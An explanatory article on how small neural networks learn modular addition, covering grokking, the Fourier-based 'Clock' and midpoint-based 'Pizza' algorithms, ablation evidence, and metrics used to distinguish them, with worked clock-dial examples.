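# Neural networks that do modular addition with Fourier features, and whether their algorithms are human-interpretable

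## Modular addition, how people do it, and what a network is given

Modular addition means adding two whole numbers and keeping only the remainder after division by a fixed number p, the modulus. On a 12-hour clock, where the modulus is 12, five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock, because 10 + 5 = 15, and 15 divided by 12 leaves a remainder of 3. Mathematicians write this as 10 + 5 = 3 (mod 12) and number the hours from 0 to 11, so the 12 at the top of the dial counts as 0. Carl Friedrich Gauss set out the modern theory in 1801, and anyone who calculates with hours, weekdays or months uses part of it.

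Since 2022 modular addition has also served as a test case in machine learning. Researchers train a small neural network to do it, then take the network apart to find out how it arrives at its answers. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training sets by repeated small corrections. This kind of analysis is called mechanistic interpretability. Modular addition suits it because every question has one right answer and there are few enough questions to run them all. The networks convert the numbers into sine and cosine waves and combine the waves, rather than counting round the dial. Whether humans can interpret this procedure is disputed, and part of the dispute depends on the standard of comparison, which is how people do the sum themselves.

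### Three ways to do the sum by hand

A child who can recite the hours can work out 10 + 5 on a clock without arithmetic by starting at ten and counting off five hours on their fingers: "eleven, twelve, one, two, three". Someone at ease with numbers will add to get 15, then subtract 12 because 15 is too large for the dial. A third method is to turn the hour hand. The hours are 30° apart, so ten o'clock is 300° from the top, and five more hours add 150°. The total is 450°, or one full turn plus 90°, which is the position of the 3. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, work through 10 + 3 = 1 this way and call the method familiar to anyone who has learned to read a clock.

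Psychologists have evidence that some people do modular addition by reciting a list and others by calculating. Bassetti, Clarke and Trenkic (2018), in *The linguistic transparency of first language calendar terms affects calendar calculations*, asked 18 English native speakers and 18 Chinese–English bilinguals to name the month seven months after, or before, a given one. English month names don't show a month's place in the year, whereas the Chinese name for January is "one month". On the forward questions, all the bilinguals who described their strategy reported doing arithmetic. One explained that November is 11, 11 plus 7 is 18, and 18 minus 12 is 6, so the answer is June. Among the English speakers, 80% reported reciting the list of months.

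The response times fit the reports. English speakers needed between four and five seconds going forward and more than eight going backward, and a memorised list is harder to recite in reverse. The bilinguals were about equally quick in both directions when the answer fell within the same year. They slowed from 4.2 seconds to 6.2 on backward questions that crossed the year boundary, where the arithmetic needs an extra step with the 12. The groups were small, and the task used months rather than hours. Every month strategy the participants reported was a recitation or a calculation. Nobody described turning an imagined hand, so the case for the angle method as a human procedure rests more on the shape of the dial than on this sort of evidence.

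The three procedures use different facts about the numbers. Reciting requires knowing their order, including that the list restarts after its last item, and counting the steps. Adding and subtracting requires knowing their size, for example that 15 is 3 more than 12. Turning a hand requires the numbers to be evenly spaced in order around the circle, but it doesn't require checking whether the total is too large, because a full turn brings the hand back to where it started.

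### What goes in and what comes out

The networks in these experiments start with none of those facts. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper that began this line of work, used "discrete symbols with no internal structure". For a 12-hour clock, each hour would be given as a one-hot vector, a list of twelve numbers that are all 0 except for a 1 in the slot for that hour. Any two of these vectors are the same distance apart, so ten is no closer to eleven than it is to four. If an experimenter shuffled the names of the numbers consistently throughout the table, the network would face the same task.

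Power and colleagues point out that a network that receives only labels cannot distinguish addition modulo p − 1 from multiplication modulo p (leaving out zero) when p is prime. For example, modulo 5, the numbers 1, 2, 4 and 3 are successive powers of 2, since 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, which leaves a remainder of 3. To multiply two of them, we add their exponents, which start again after four. The multiplication table modulo 5 is therefore the addition table modulo 4 with different labels.

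Experimenters train the network on part of the p × p table of sums and test it on the rest, a task Power and colleagues compare to filling in the blanks of a Sudoku. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues used the modulus 113, which gives 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs, and trained on 30% of them. Their network receives three symbols, the two numbers and an equals sign, and they read its answer at the position of the equals sign.

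The network produces a score, called a logit, for each of the p possible answers, and its output is the answer with the highest score. Balcells (2024), in *Grokking Modular Addition*, a worked replication of the 113 experiment, points out that this makes the sum a classification task, like sorting photographs into cats, dogs and parrots. Training gives no credit for a near miss, so if the right answer is 3, then 4 is as wrong as 9.

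A few standard parts connect the one-hot vectors to the logits. The embedding is a table that replaces each symbol with a list of learned values, 128 in the network that Nanda and colleagues studied. A neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a nonlinear function to the result. The function here is usually ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer is a set of neurons working in parallel, 512 in the same network.

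The nonlinear step is necessary. Without it, a stack of weighted sums is equivalent to a single weighted sum, in which each input contributes separately to every score. A sum like this cannot get the whole table right, because its average score for the correct answer over all pairs of inputs equals its average score for the answer one hour later.

Attention distinguishes a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, from other networks. It sets how much each input position contributes to the position where the answer forms. Because these contributions can depend on the inputs, attention can in effect multiply one input by another. In the network that Balcells examined, the equals sign's attention was, on average, split equally between the two numbers, with almost none on itself. This makes sense because 10 + 5 and 5 + 10 give the same answer.

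### Waves round a dial

To put a number on a circle one needs two coordinates, a cosine and a sine. On the ordinary 12-hour dial the number 10 stands at 300°, and its coordinates are cos 300° = 0.5 and sin 300° = −0.87. But the hours can also go round faster. If each hour is a step of 150° instead of 30°, the hours from 0 to 12 make five full turns, and 10 lands at 1,500°, which is four turns and 60°. The number of turns is the frequency, k. In general the pair

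cos(2πkx/p), sin(2πkx/p)

is the Fourier feature of the number x at frequency k, where 2π stands for a full turn.

At frequency 5, the twelve hours still occupy twelve separate points, but their order around the circle becomes 0, 5, 10, 3, 8, 1 and so on, with neighbours differing by five. At frequency 2, some hours share a point, as 3 and 9 do. With a prime modulus p, every number has its own point at any frequency k from 1 to p − 1. The moduli in the best-known experiments, 59, 97 and 113, are all prime. Frequencies k and p − k go around the same points in opposite directions, so the modulus 113 has 56 distinct frequencies.

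The discrete Fourier transform finds which frequencies a list of values contains. For example, suppose a quantity inside a network has the values 3, 1, −1, 1 for the inputs 0, 1, 2, 3 on a four-hour dial. The average of these values is 1. The cosine wave of frequency 1 has the values 1, 0, −1, 0 at the same inputs. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products gives 3 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 4. Dividing by half the length of the list gives 2, which is the amount of this wave in the list. The same sum is 1 − 1 = 0 for the matching sine wave (0, 1, 0, −1) and 3 − 1 − 1 − 1 = 0 for the wave of frequency 2 (1, −1, 1, −1). The list is therefore 1 plus twice the cosine wave of frequency 1.

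The same calculation on the one-hot list 1, 0, 0, 0 gives an average of 0.25, plus 0.5 times the frequency-1 cosine, plus 0.25 times the frequency-2 wave (for which one divides by the full length of the list). Every frequency is present, so the raw input is not one of the special lists that can be built from just one or two waves.

To apply the transform to a trained network, a researcher takes a single embedding value across all the symbols from 0 to p − 1 and uses those p values as the list. Balcells describes a dense, wavy curve turning into a handful of spikes. The transform loses no information, since the original list can be rebuilt from the amounts of each wave. The few frequencies a trained network relies on are called its key frequencies.

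### A forgotten training run

The circle was discovered by accident. Power and colleagues were training small transformers, with two layers and about 400,000 weights, on the tables of a dozen operations, including addition modulo 97. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?*, one network had memorised its training examples but was failing on the rest. Researchers would normally stop training at that point, but the team member in charge went on vacation and left it running. Later the network suddenly became accurate on sums that were not in its training data. The team named this late jump grokking, after a word the novelist Robert Heinlein coined for very thorough understanding.

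The opening curve in Power and colleagues' paper shows division modulo 97, not addition. The network trained on half the table and got close to perfect accuracy on those examples in under 1,000 steps, but it needed nearly a million to do as well on the held-back examples. Power and colleagues set up that run to show how late the jump can come. They left out weight decay, which constantly pulls the weights towards zero. In another of their comparisons, weight decay more than halved the data a network needed, relative to most alternatives. The two accuracies tended to rise together when networks trained on a larger share of the table, so the long delay is specific to small training sets and particular settings.

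For modular addition, they also took the weights of the output layer, which hold one list of values for each possible answer, and plotted them in two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that keeps similar lists close together. In some networks the numbers formed a ring, and a line drawn from each number to the one eight higher ran around it. A wave with a frequency above 1 would produce that sort of reordering, just as frequency 5 puts 0, 5 and 10 side by side on the 12-hour dial. The circle was not built into the data. Still, t-SNE distorts distances, and a ring shows only how the numbers are arranged. A network could use that arrangement to add in more than one way.

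### Four questions in one word

Calling an account of a network's procedure "human-interpretable" might mean that it is legible: a trained reader can state it in full and follow it step by step. It might instead mean that the account is faithful, and describes what the network computes rather than another procedure that gives the same answers. In the month experiment, reciters and calculators both reach June, so researchers needed response times and the participants' own reports to tell them apart. With a network, researchers can intervene directly. Nanda and colleagues use "faithful" for tests in which they replace parts of the network with the corresponding parts of their proposed algorithm and check whether performance holds up.

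The other two meanings concern people more than networks. A procedure is familiar if it resembles the way people do the task, though the month experiment is a reminder that people do it in different ways. It is designable if a person with the same task and the same parts would plausibly choose it. A procedure can be designable without being familiar. Hardly anyone multiplies in their head by shifting and adding binary digits, yet engineers design circuits that do exactly that. A Quanta Magazine article calls Fourier transforms a very weird way for most of us to do this kind of addition, then quotes Neel Nanda as saying that the method makes a lot of sense for something built out of linear algebra. Both remarks can be true, because the first is about familiarity and the second is about design.

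The names in the literature make it easy to confuse the two. Zhong and colleagues call one of the network algorithms the Clock and describe it as familiar, although it works by multiplying sines and cosines. They call another algorithm, the Pizza, "less intuitive, but comprehensible", and it starts from the same circles. The Clock operates on Fourier features, and the position of the hour hand on an ordinary clock, written as two coordinates, is itself a Fourier feature with k = 1, so "Fourier features" and "clock arithmetic" are not opposites.

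## The trigonometric-identity algorithm found inside a trained transformer

Nanda and colleagues found the Clock algorithm by taking apart one small transformer. They called it Fourier multiplication because it adds two numbers by multiplying waves, and Zhong and colleagues later named it the Clock. In the talk *Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda (2024) recalled that he chose the problem because of grokking, and bet that taking apart a network that had grokked would show him what the late jump consisted of. He gave the network only the sums and a penalty for wrong answers, with no hint of a trigonometric method.

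The network adds modulo 113 and has a single layer. Its four attention heads, which run in parallel, carry information from the two numbers to the equals sign. There, 512 ReLU neurons process the information, and a final set of weights turns their outputs into scores for the possible answers. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of the pairs, or about 3,800 sums. They ran 40,000 epochs, or passes through this training set, with a strong weight decay of 1. The network soon got the training sums right, but it needed around 10,000 epochs to do nearly as well on sums it had never seen.

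### Adding angles by multiplying

A person with a protractor can add 300° and 150° directly. A network that stores each number as a cosine and a sine has no angles to add, only coordinates, and adding the coordinates of two points does not add their angles. A pair of identities from school trigonometry gets round this:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

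In the earlier example of 10 + 5 on the 12-hour clock, 10 is at 300°, with cosine 0.5 and sine −0.866, and 5 is at 150°, with cosine −0.866 and sine 0.5. The cosine of the combined angle is 0.5 × (−0.866) − (−0.866) × 0.5 = −0.433 + 0.433 = 0. The sine is (−0.866) × (−0.866) + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 + 0.25 = 1. A cosine of 0 and a sine of 1 correspond to 90°, the position of the 3. The calculation never produces the number 15 or the angle 450°, so it doesn't need to subtract 12.

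The network still has to turn this point into a choice among twelve answers. It scores each candidate hour c, standing at angle C, by the cosine of the angle between that hour and the point. A third identity splits this score into parts:

cos(A + B − C) = cos(A + B) cos C + sin(A + B) sin C

In the example, cos(A + B) is 0 and sin(A + B) is 1, so each hour's score is the sine of its angle. The 3 has the highest score, 1. The 2 and the 4 score 0.866, the 6 and the 12 score 0, and the 9 scores −1.

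For a general modulus p and frequency k, one step round the circle is k/p of a full turn. If w is that angle, the number a is at angle wa, and the score for answer c is cos(w(a + b − c)). This score reaches its maximum of 1 exactly when c is the remainder when a + b is divided by p.

A transformer can do most of this easily. Its embedding is a lookup table, so it can store the cosine and sine of every number. The output layer can compute the scores because cos C and sin C are constants for each answer and can serve as weights. The hard step is in between, where the network has to multiply something that depends on a by something that depends on b. Weighted sums cannot do that, so the network uses attention and the neurons for the multiplication.

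### Why one circle is not enough

With perfect arithmetic, a single circle would be enough, because the right answer always scores highest. But the 113 points on the circle are only 3.2° apart, and the cosine of 3.2° is 0.9985, so the next-highest score is only 0.0015 lower. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the same weakness: when 13 is the right answer, 12 and 14 also get high scores. A higher frequency changes which answers come second but doesn't widen the gap. At frequency 14, the answers off by 8 come second, because eight steps of 14 make 112, one short of a full circle.

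The gap matters because the training loss depends on probabilities, which the softmax function computes from the scores. A gap of 6.9 makes the right answer a thousand times as probable as its rival. A network with one circle would have to multiply its cosines by about 4,500 to get a gap that large, and weight decay penalises the large weights this would take.

Using several circles solves the problem, because a wrong answer that is close to the right one on one circle is usually far from it on another. The trained network used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five are weighted equally, the scores for the right answer and two wrong ones are as follows.

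| Frequency | Right answer | Off by 8 | Off by 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.990 | 0.962 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.819 | 0.341 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.986 | 0.945 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.418 | −0.651 |
| Total | 5 | 1.40 | 2.59 |

The answer off by 8 nearly ties on frequency 14 but scores only 1.40 out of 5 overall. The correct answer leads its strongest rival, the answer off by 16, by 2.41, which is more than 1,500 times the lead that one circle provides. Multiplying the cosines by about 3 is now enough for the thousandfold advantage. Nanda and colleagues use the physics term constructive interference for this effect, because the waves all peak together at the right answer and fall out of step elsewhere. These figures weight the five waves equally for simplicity, but in the network they examined, the waves at frequencies 42 and 52 are roughly one and a half times as strong as the other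 three.

A larger modulus needs only a few more frequencies. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) models a network whose frequencies are chosen at random, and derives that a number of frequencies proportional to the logarithm of the modulus is enough for the correct answer to score well above the others.

### Reading the waves out of the weights

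Nanda first saw patterns repeating at regular intervals wherever he looked in the network, so he applied a Fourier transform. Only six of the 56 distinct frequencies were noticeably present in the embedding, and the later parts of the network used five of those six. Before training, the embedding was a table of random numbers, which contained every frequency in similar amounts.

The scores are just as sparse. Each score depends on both a and b, so Nanda and colleagues took the transform along both inputs, which gives 12,769 possible components. Only 20 were of significant size, and these are the four products of a sine or cosine of a with a sine or cosine of b, at each of the five key frequencies. Nanda calls the repeating patterns a suggestive hint and not a proof, which seems right, because a sparse spectrum shows which waves a network uses but not how it combines them.

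The output layer provides a sharper test. The weights from the 512 neurons to the 113 scores could contain 113 independent patterns. Nanda and colleagues found that ten patterns, one cosine and one sine over the possible answers for each key frequency, account for almost all of the weights. When they rebuilt the weights from those ten patterns alone, the remainder was under 0.55% of the size of the original. These are the patterns the scoring step requires, since it uses cos C and sin C as weights.

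Each of the ten patterns also defines a weighted sum of the neurons, and the algorithm predicts the value of that sum for every pair of inputs. For example, the sum for the frequency-14 cosine should be a multiple of cos(w(a + b)), so its Fourier transform should contain cos wa cos wb and sin wa sin wb with coefficients of equal size and opposite sign. The measured coefficients were 44.6 and −43.6. The predicted wave explained 93% of the variance in this sum across input pairs, and the predictions for all ten sums explained between 93% and 98%.

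They then fitted a formula to the scores themselves. There are 113 × 113 × 113 scores, more than 1.4 million, one for each combination of two inputs and a possible answer. The formula had only five adjustable values, one strength for each key frequency, and it explained 95% of the scores' variance.

The matching coefficients show that the neurons contain the wave cos(w(a + b)), but not how the network computed it. This wave equals cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb no matter how a network produces it, so any network whose neurons contain it will show those two terms in those proportions. Determining whether the network multiplied sines and cosines requires examining the attention heads, which come before the neurons.

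### How attention multiplies two numbers

An attention head divides its weight between the two inputs. Nanda and colleagues found that the share going to a was close to

0.5 + α(cos wa − cos wb)

for a constant α, plus a smaller term of the same form in sines. The full expression explained between 98% and 99% of the variance for each of the four heads. The share going to b is whatever remains.

Now suppose that each number x sends the value sin wx through the head. The equals sign receives a's share times sin wa, plus b's share times sin wb. This comes to

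½(sin wa + sin wb) + α(cos wa − cos wb)(sin wa − sin wb)

When we multiply out the two brackets, the terms that mix a and b add up to −(sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb), which equals −sin(w(a + b)). Every other term depends on only one of the two numbers. The head has produced the sine of the combined angle, plus extra terms for later parts of the network to cancel.

Two of the four heads work in roughly this way, one at frequency 35 and one at frequency 52. The other two both attend at frequency 42, but their patterns are mirror images and they carry nearly the same values, so their products cancel. Nanda and colleagues conclude that this pair amplifies the embedding, and suggest that weight decay had kept the embedding small. The multiplication for frequencies 14, 41 and 42 must therefore happen in the ReLU neurons, in a way that their analysis leaves largely unexplained.

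For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula containing only waves of one frequency and products of two such waves explains more than 85% of the variance in the neuron's output. The neurons fall into groups by frequency. The 44 neurons in the frequency-14 group, for example, affect the scores only through the sine and cosine of that frequency. The network in effect does a separate computation at each of five frequencies and adds the results.

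A network can fit the Clock algorithm closely on average and still depart from it locally. In a perfect Clock, turning one input through a small angle turns the result through the same angle. *Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit* (2026) tests this in a modulus-113 network with the same five key frequencies by feeding in artificial points between the whole numbers. It reports that the internal map distorts the rotation and in places reverses its direction. These in-between inputs never occur in real sums, so the distortion need not cause wrong answers. The network approximates the rotation at the 113 whole-number inputs but does not turn smoothly between them.

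### Taking parts away

Descriptions of this kind show that a formula resembles the network. To test whether the network depends on the waves in the formula, Nanda and colleagues deleted some components and replaced others, a technique called ablation. They measured the effect on the loss, the quantity that training reduces. The loss is zero when the network puts all its probability on the right answer, and 4.73 when it spreads it evenly across all 113 possible answers. The intact network had a loss of 0.00000024 on sums it had not trained on.

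Deleting any one of the key frequencies from the scores raised the loss significantly, while deleting any other frequency did no harm. Deleting everything except the key frequencies lowered the loss by 70%. A similar test looked one step earlier, at the ten weighted sums of neurons that feed the output patterns. Keeping only those ten sums halved the loss, while removing only those ten raised it to 5.27, which is worse than guessing.

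Replacing the 433 well-described neurons with their formulas raised the loss by 3% and changed no answers. A stricter version, which kept only the parts of each neuron's output that belong to cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)), cut the loss by 77%. A comparable check also supported the attention formula, since substituting a straight line for the curved function that sets the attention shares reduced the loss slightly.

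The improvements in loss matter less than the damage. The intact network already gave the right answer with near certainty, so a 70% reduction in its tiny loss changes little. Nanda and colleagues applied the same reasoning to an increase when they removed a connection that lets information bypass the neurons. The loss nearly quadrupled, but they treated this as negligible because accuracy did not change. The more important result is that the loss is near zero with only the key frequencies and worse than chance without them. This rules out the possibility that the waves are a by-product of training and the network computes its answers some other way.

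### The algorithm forms before the jump

To find when the algorithm formed, Nanda and colleagues applied the same deletions to copies of the network saved earlier in training and tracked two losses. The restricted loss is the loss when only the key frequencies remain in the scores, so it falls as the Clock becomes able to do the sums on its own. The excluded loss is the loss on the training sums when the key frequencies are removed. It stays low while the network relies on memorized answers and rises as the network comes to rely on those frequencies.

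For the first 1,400 epochs the network memorised, and the frequencies it would eventually use played no part. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400 its visible performance hardly changed, and it still got the training sums right and the unseen ones wrong. But the excluded loss rose steadily through this period, so the network was using waves to answer more and more of the training sums. The loss on unseen sums dropped suddenly only between about epochs 9,400 and 14,000, and the Clock was largely in place by then. In this phase, which Nanda and colleagues call cleanup, weight decay removed the leftover memorised material that had been interfering with answers to new sums.

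Grokking looks abrupt because accuracy on unseen sums stays low until the trigonometric algorithm has formed and the memorized solution has faded. Nanda and colleagues could measure this progress only in retrospect, because their measures require the key frequencies, which they identified in the finished network. They note that they cannot predict when the jump will come.

### From one network to others

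Analyzing a single network is enough to prove that ordinary training can produce the Clock and that people can find it afterwards, but not to establish how often this happens. Nanda claims only that mechanistic understanding is possible "at least in some contexts". Some later researchers argue that trained networks do not implement the Clock in practice at all.

Nanda and colleagues trained four more networks with the same design as their main example but different random starting weights. Each had three or four key frequencies instead of five, and the set was different every time. The key frequencies were 2, 9, 19 and 31 in one network and 40, 44 and 53 in another. In all four, removing the key frequencies raised the loss above the level of random guessing, and removing everything else lowered it. The algorithm was the same in outline across the networks.

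They also varied the number of layers, the modulus and the share of sums used for training. Networks that trained on 60% or more of the table learned the unseen sums without delay and also developed the key frequencies and the waves of the sum, so the Clock does not depend on grokking. The same kind of formula, with one strength for each key frequency, explained 99% of the variance in the scores of a network with three key frequencies, trained on 70% of the table. But it explained only 64% for a network with two key frequencies, trained on 80%, even though that network answered almost every sum correctly.

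The largest departures came in networks trained with dropout instead of weight decay. Dropout discourages memorisation by switching off a random selection of neurons at each training step. These networks did not have sparse embeddings, and those with the lightest dropout used eight or nine frequencies, with 71% to 74% of the variance in their scores explained. Nanda and colleagues suspect that these networks needed longer training, and that dropout forces a network to keep spare copies of its working parts. Their claim that every successful network implements some variation of the algorithm applies to the networks trained with weight decay.

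Other researchers have found similar structure in different designs. Rangamani (2025), in *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks*, trained a recurrent network, which reads its inputs one after another and has no attention, on addition modulo 113. The network learned six frequencies. Removing any one of them left accuracy above 99%, and removing all six reduced it to chance, under 1%. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, used an image generator that receives pictures of two letters representing numbers modulo 23 and draws the letter for their sum. When each number had one fixed picture, they recovered waves of the sum at four main frequencies, with 87% to 96% of the variance explained. They leave open how far the mechanism applies to other tasks.

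The multiplication table for a prime modulus is an addition table with different labels, as Power and colleagues pointed out, which makes multiplication a natural test case. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) extends the analysis to a transformer trained on multiplication, using waves that run over the exponents instead of the numbers themselves. Earlier researchers who studied multiplication with the ordinary Fourier transform had reported that the network used all frequencies, with no clear pattern, but a network can look disordered when it is described with the wrong waves.

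A clear spectrum can mislead about which algorithm a network uses. Rangamani's final check found cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) in the recurrent network's last internal state, and he concludes from this that the network uses Fourier multiplication. But the last state would contain those waves whether the network had multiplied sines and cosines or combined the two points on the circle in some other way.

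## The pizza algorithm found when attention is held constant

Another way to combine two points on a circle is to take their midpoint. Zhong and colleagues found that a small transformer did this when its attention was held constant and so could not multiply its inputs. They called this algorithm the Pizza because it works inside the circle, where a pizza has its toppings, rather than along the rim.

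"The Clock and the Pizza" compares two one-layer transformers, Model A and Model B, that add modulo 59. Each has four attention heads and 512 ReLU neurons, and was trained on 80% of the 3,481 possible pairs. Model B has ordinary attention, like the modulus-113 network that Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered. In Model A, every head gives both numbers the same fixed weight, so it can only add their representations.

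Model A learned the Pizza algorithm and Model B learned the Clock algorithm. (A sentence at the start of the paper's fourth section reverses these labels, but the measurements and the rest of the text match the assignment given here.) Both models arranged the 59 numbers in circles, so the circles alone don't show which algorithm a model uses.

### Averaging two points

In the example of 10 + 5 on the 12-hour dial, 10 is the point (0.5, −0.866), at 300°, and 5 is the point (−0.866, 0.5), at 150°. Their average is (−0.183, −0.183). It is 0.259 from the centre, in the direction 225°, halfway between 150° and 300°. Doubling 225° gives 450°, or one full turn plus 90°, the position of the 3.

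Two more identities from school trigonometry show why this works:

cos A + cos B = 2 cos((A − B)/2) cos((A + B)/2)

sin A + sin B = 2 cos((A − B)/2) sin((A + B)/2)

Halving both lines gives the coordinates of the midpoint, which is the point on the circle at angle (A + B)/2 scaled by cos((A − B)/2). On a circle of frequency k, where one step is the angle w, the midpoint of a and b is therefore cos(w(a − b)/2) times the point at angle w(a + b)/2. Its direction depends on the sum of the inputs, and its distance from the centre depends only on their difference.

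When the factor is negative, the midpoint lies on the opposite side of the centre from the average angle. For 11 + 4, the angles are 330° and 120°, so their average is 225°, but the midpoint is at 45°. Doubling either angle gives the same direction, 90°, because the half-turn between them becomes a full turn. The six pairs of hours that add up to 3 come out as follows.

| Pair | Distance of midpoint from centre | Direction of midpoint | Direction doubled |
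|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 2 | 0.966 | 45° | 90° |
| 12 + 3 | 0.707 | 45° | 90° |
| 11 + 4 | 0.259 | 45° | 90° |
| 10 + 5 | 0.259 | 225° | 450° = 90° |
| 9 + 6 | 0.707 | 225° | 450° = 90° |
| 8 + 7 | 0.966 | 225° | 450° = 90° |

All six midpoints lie on one line through the centre. Each of the twelve answers has its own line, and neighbouring lines are 15° apart. The points nearest to each line form two thin slices on opposite sides of the centre, so the dial divides into 24 slices, two for each answer. To find the sum, the network has to determine which slice the midpoint is in.

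Someone with a paper dial and a ruler could also do this by drawing a line between the two hours, marking its midpoint, and seeing which of the twelve lines through the centre it falls on. Nobody learns to add hours this way, which is presumably why Zhong and colleagues consider the Pizza less intuitive than the "familiar" Clock. But reading a clock doesn't involve the multiplication inside Model B either.

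### Doubling the angle without multiplying

The network has the coordinates of the midpoint and needs to double its direction. The textbook formula for this is cos 2t = cos² t − sin² t, but squaring is a form of multiplication, which Model A has no direct way to do. Zhong and colleagues point out that absolute values do nearly as well:

|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t

Both sides equal 1 at 0°, 0 at 45° and −1 at 90°, and they never differ by more than 0.17. Two ReLU neurons are enough to compute an absolute value. One outputs x when x is positive, the other outputs −x when x is negative, and their sum is |x|.

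For a midpoint with coordinates x and y, the difference |x| − |y| gives the cosine of the doubled angle, scaled by the midpoint's distance from the centre. The same calculation with the axes turned by 45° gives the matching sine, |x + y|/√2 − |x − y|/√2. For 10 + 5, both coordinates are −0.183, so the cosine part is 0.183 − 0.183 = 0 and the sine part is 0.366/1.414 − 0 = 0.259. The new point (0, 0.259) is at 90°, which is the correct angle.

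The last step, scoring each candidate hour, is the same as in the Clock. The 3 scores 0.259, the 2 and the 4 score 0.224, and the 9 scores −0.259. In general, the score for answer c is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c))

The Pizza algorithm scores each candidate answer by multiplying the Clock's score by a factor that is the same for every candidate. The right answer therefore still scores highest, but its lead shrinks when the factor is small.

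The trained networks use a more complicated combination of neurons than these two pairs of absolute values. In a related network with no attention, Zhong and colleagues found that 44 hidden units were used for one circle, and that their weighted sum closely followed a cosine of twice the angle. The Pizza needs only sums, which constant attention provides, and absolute values, which ReLU provides, whereas the Clock needs multiplication. The same method could account for some of the frequencies in the modulus-113 network for which the ReLU neurons had to do the multiplication because the attention heads did not.

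The extra factor is hard to avoid in a network of this kind. Zhong and colleagues prove that any sum of sines and cosines of two angles A and B that treats both angles alike equals cos((A − B)/2) times something that depends only on A + B. A ReLU neuron with no constant term preserves this scaling, since halving its input halves its output. For this reason, they define the Pizza by the pattern in its scores rather than by a particular arrangement of neurons, so two networks could both count as Pizzas and still double the angle in different ways.

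### Numbers on opposite sides of the dial

The method fails for 10 + 4. The two hours are at 300° and 120°, opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the dial. The centre has no direction to double, so every candidate scores 0. The same happens for 11 + 5, 12 + 6, 1 + 7, 2 + 8 and 3 + 9. These six sums have different answers but the same midpoint, so no later step can separate them. The Clock avoids this problem because it gives the right answer the same score whatever the distance between the inputs.

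With an odd modulus such as 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite on any circle, and the most nearly opposite pairs have a factor of 0.027. For these pairs, the correct answer leads the runner-up by 0.00015, compared with 0.0057 when a number is added to itself. The correct answer still comes first in exact arithmetic, but any small irregularity in the network can put a wrong answer ahead of it.

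Using several circles helps the Pizza for much the same reason it helps the Clock. Model A relies mainly on three circles, with frequencies 3, 17 and 44. Numbers that are 26 apart are nearly opposite on the frequency 17 circle, where their factor is only 0.027, but their factor is 0.53 at frequency 3 and 0.34 at frequency 44. The other two circles can therefore determine the answer, though by a smaller margin than usual.

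Zhong and colleagues tested this by reducing Model A's embedding to one circle at a time. They used principal component analysis, which ranks the directions in which a set of points varies most, and kept two directions for each circle. With one circle, the model answered 32.8% of the sums correctly. It was almost always right for some differences between the inputs and always wrong for others. With three circles, its accuracy rose to 91.4%. Model B's accuracy with one circle did not vary with the difference between the inputs, and with three circles it reached 100%. Model A's pattern of errors is strong evidence that it uses the pizza algorithm, because the pattern follows from the geometry of midpoints and would otherwise be a strange coincidence.

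The Pizza formula also fits Model A's scores. For each of the three circles taken alone, it explained just over 99% of the variance across all 205,379 combinations of two inputs and a possible answer, while the Clock formula explained about 75%. Because the two formulas share the wave cos(w(a + b − c)), the Clock formula would explain roughly 80% of the variance even in a network that followed the Pizza formula perfectly. The 75% figure is therefore not evidence that Model A partly uses the Clock algorithm.

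### Two measures for sorting networks

Zhong and colleagues turned these differences into two measures so that they could sort large numbers of networks automatically. The first, gradient symmetricity, compares how small changes to the two inputs affect a score. The gradient of the score with respect to a number's embedding lists how much the score would change if each embedding value increased slightly. Gradient symmetricity is the cosine of the angle between the gradients for a and b, averaged over 100 randomly chosen combinations of two inputs and an answer. The cosine is 1 if the gradients point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

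The Pizza algorithm first adds the embeddings of the two inputs, a and b, so the same small change to either embedding has the same effect. The Clock algorithm multiplies the embeddings, so the effect of changing a depends on b. On a measure of how symmetric the two inputs' effects are, Model A scored 99.37% and Model B 33.36%.

Model A's high figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model's design almost guarantees it. Its heads treat both numbers identically, and only a shortcut that carries the second number past the heads could disturb the symmetry. Under the Clock formula, the similarity for any pair equals the cosine of the angle between the two inputs on the circle. For 10 and 5 this is cos 150°, or −0.87, and the average over all pairs is zero. Model B's 33% is too low for a pure Pizza, but it is also well above the Clock's average, so Model B may be doing something besides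 clean multiplication.

Distance irrelevance measures how little the score for the correct answer depends on the difference a − b between the inputs. It is the standard deviation of these scores among pairs with the same difference, averaged over all differences and divided by the standard deviation across all pairs. The result is 0 if the difference fully determines the score, as the Pizza formula predicts, and close to 1 if the difference has no effect on the score. Model A had 0.17 and Model B had 0.85. Zhong and colleagues describe values up to 0.4 as typical of the Pizza and values above that as typical of the Clock.

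A low distance irrelevance is good evidence of a Pizza, but a high one is weaker evidence of a Clock. A perfect Clock would give every correct answer the same score, leaving no variation to measure. Model B's 0.85 therefore reflects its imperfections, and shows only that they are mostly unrelated to distance. When the two measures disagree, Zhong and colleagues use distance irrelevance to decide whether a network is a Pizza, and gradient symmetricity to rule out the Clock.

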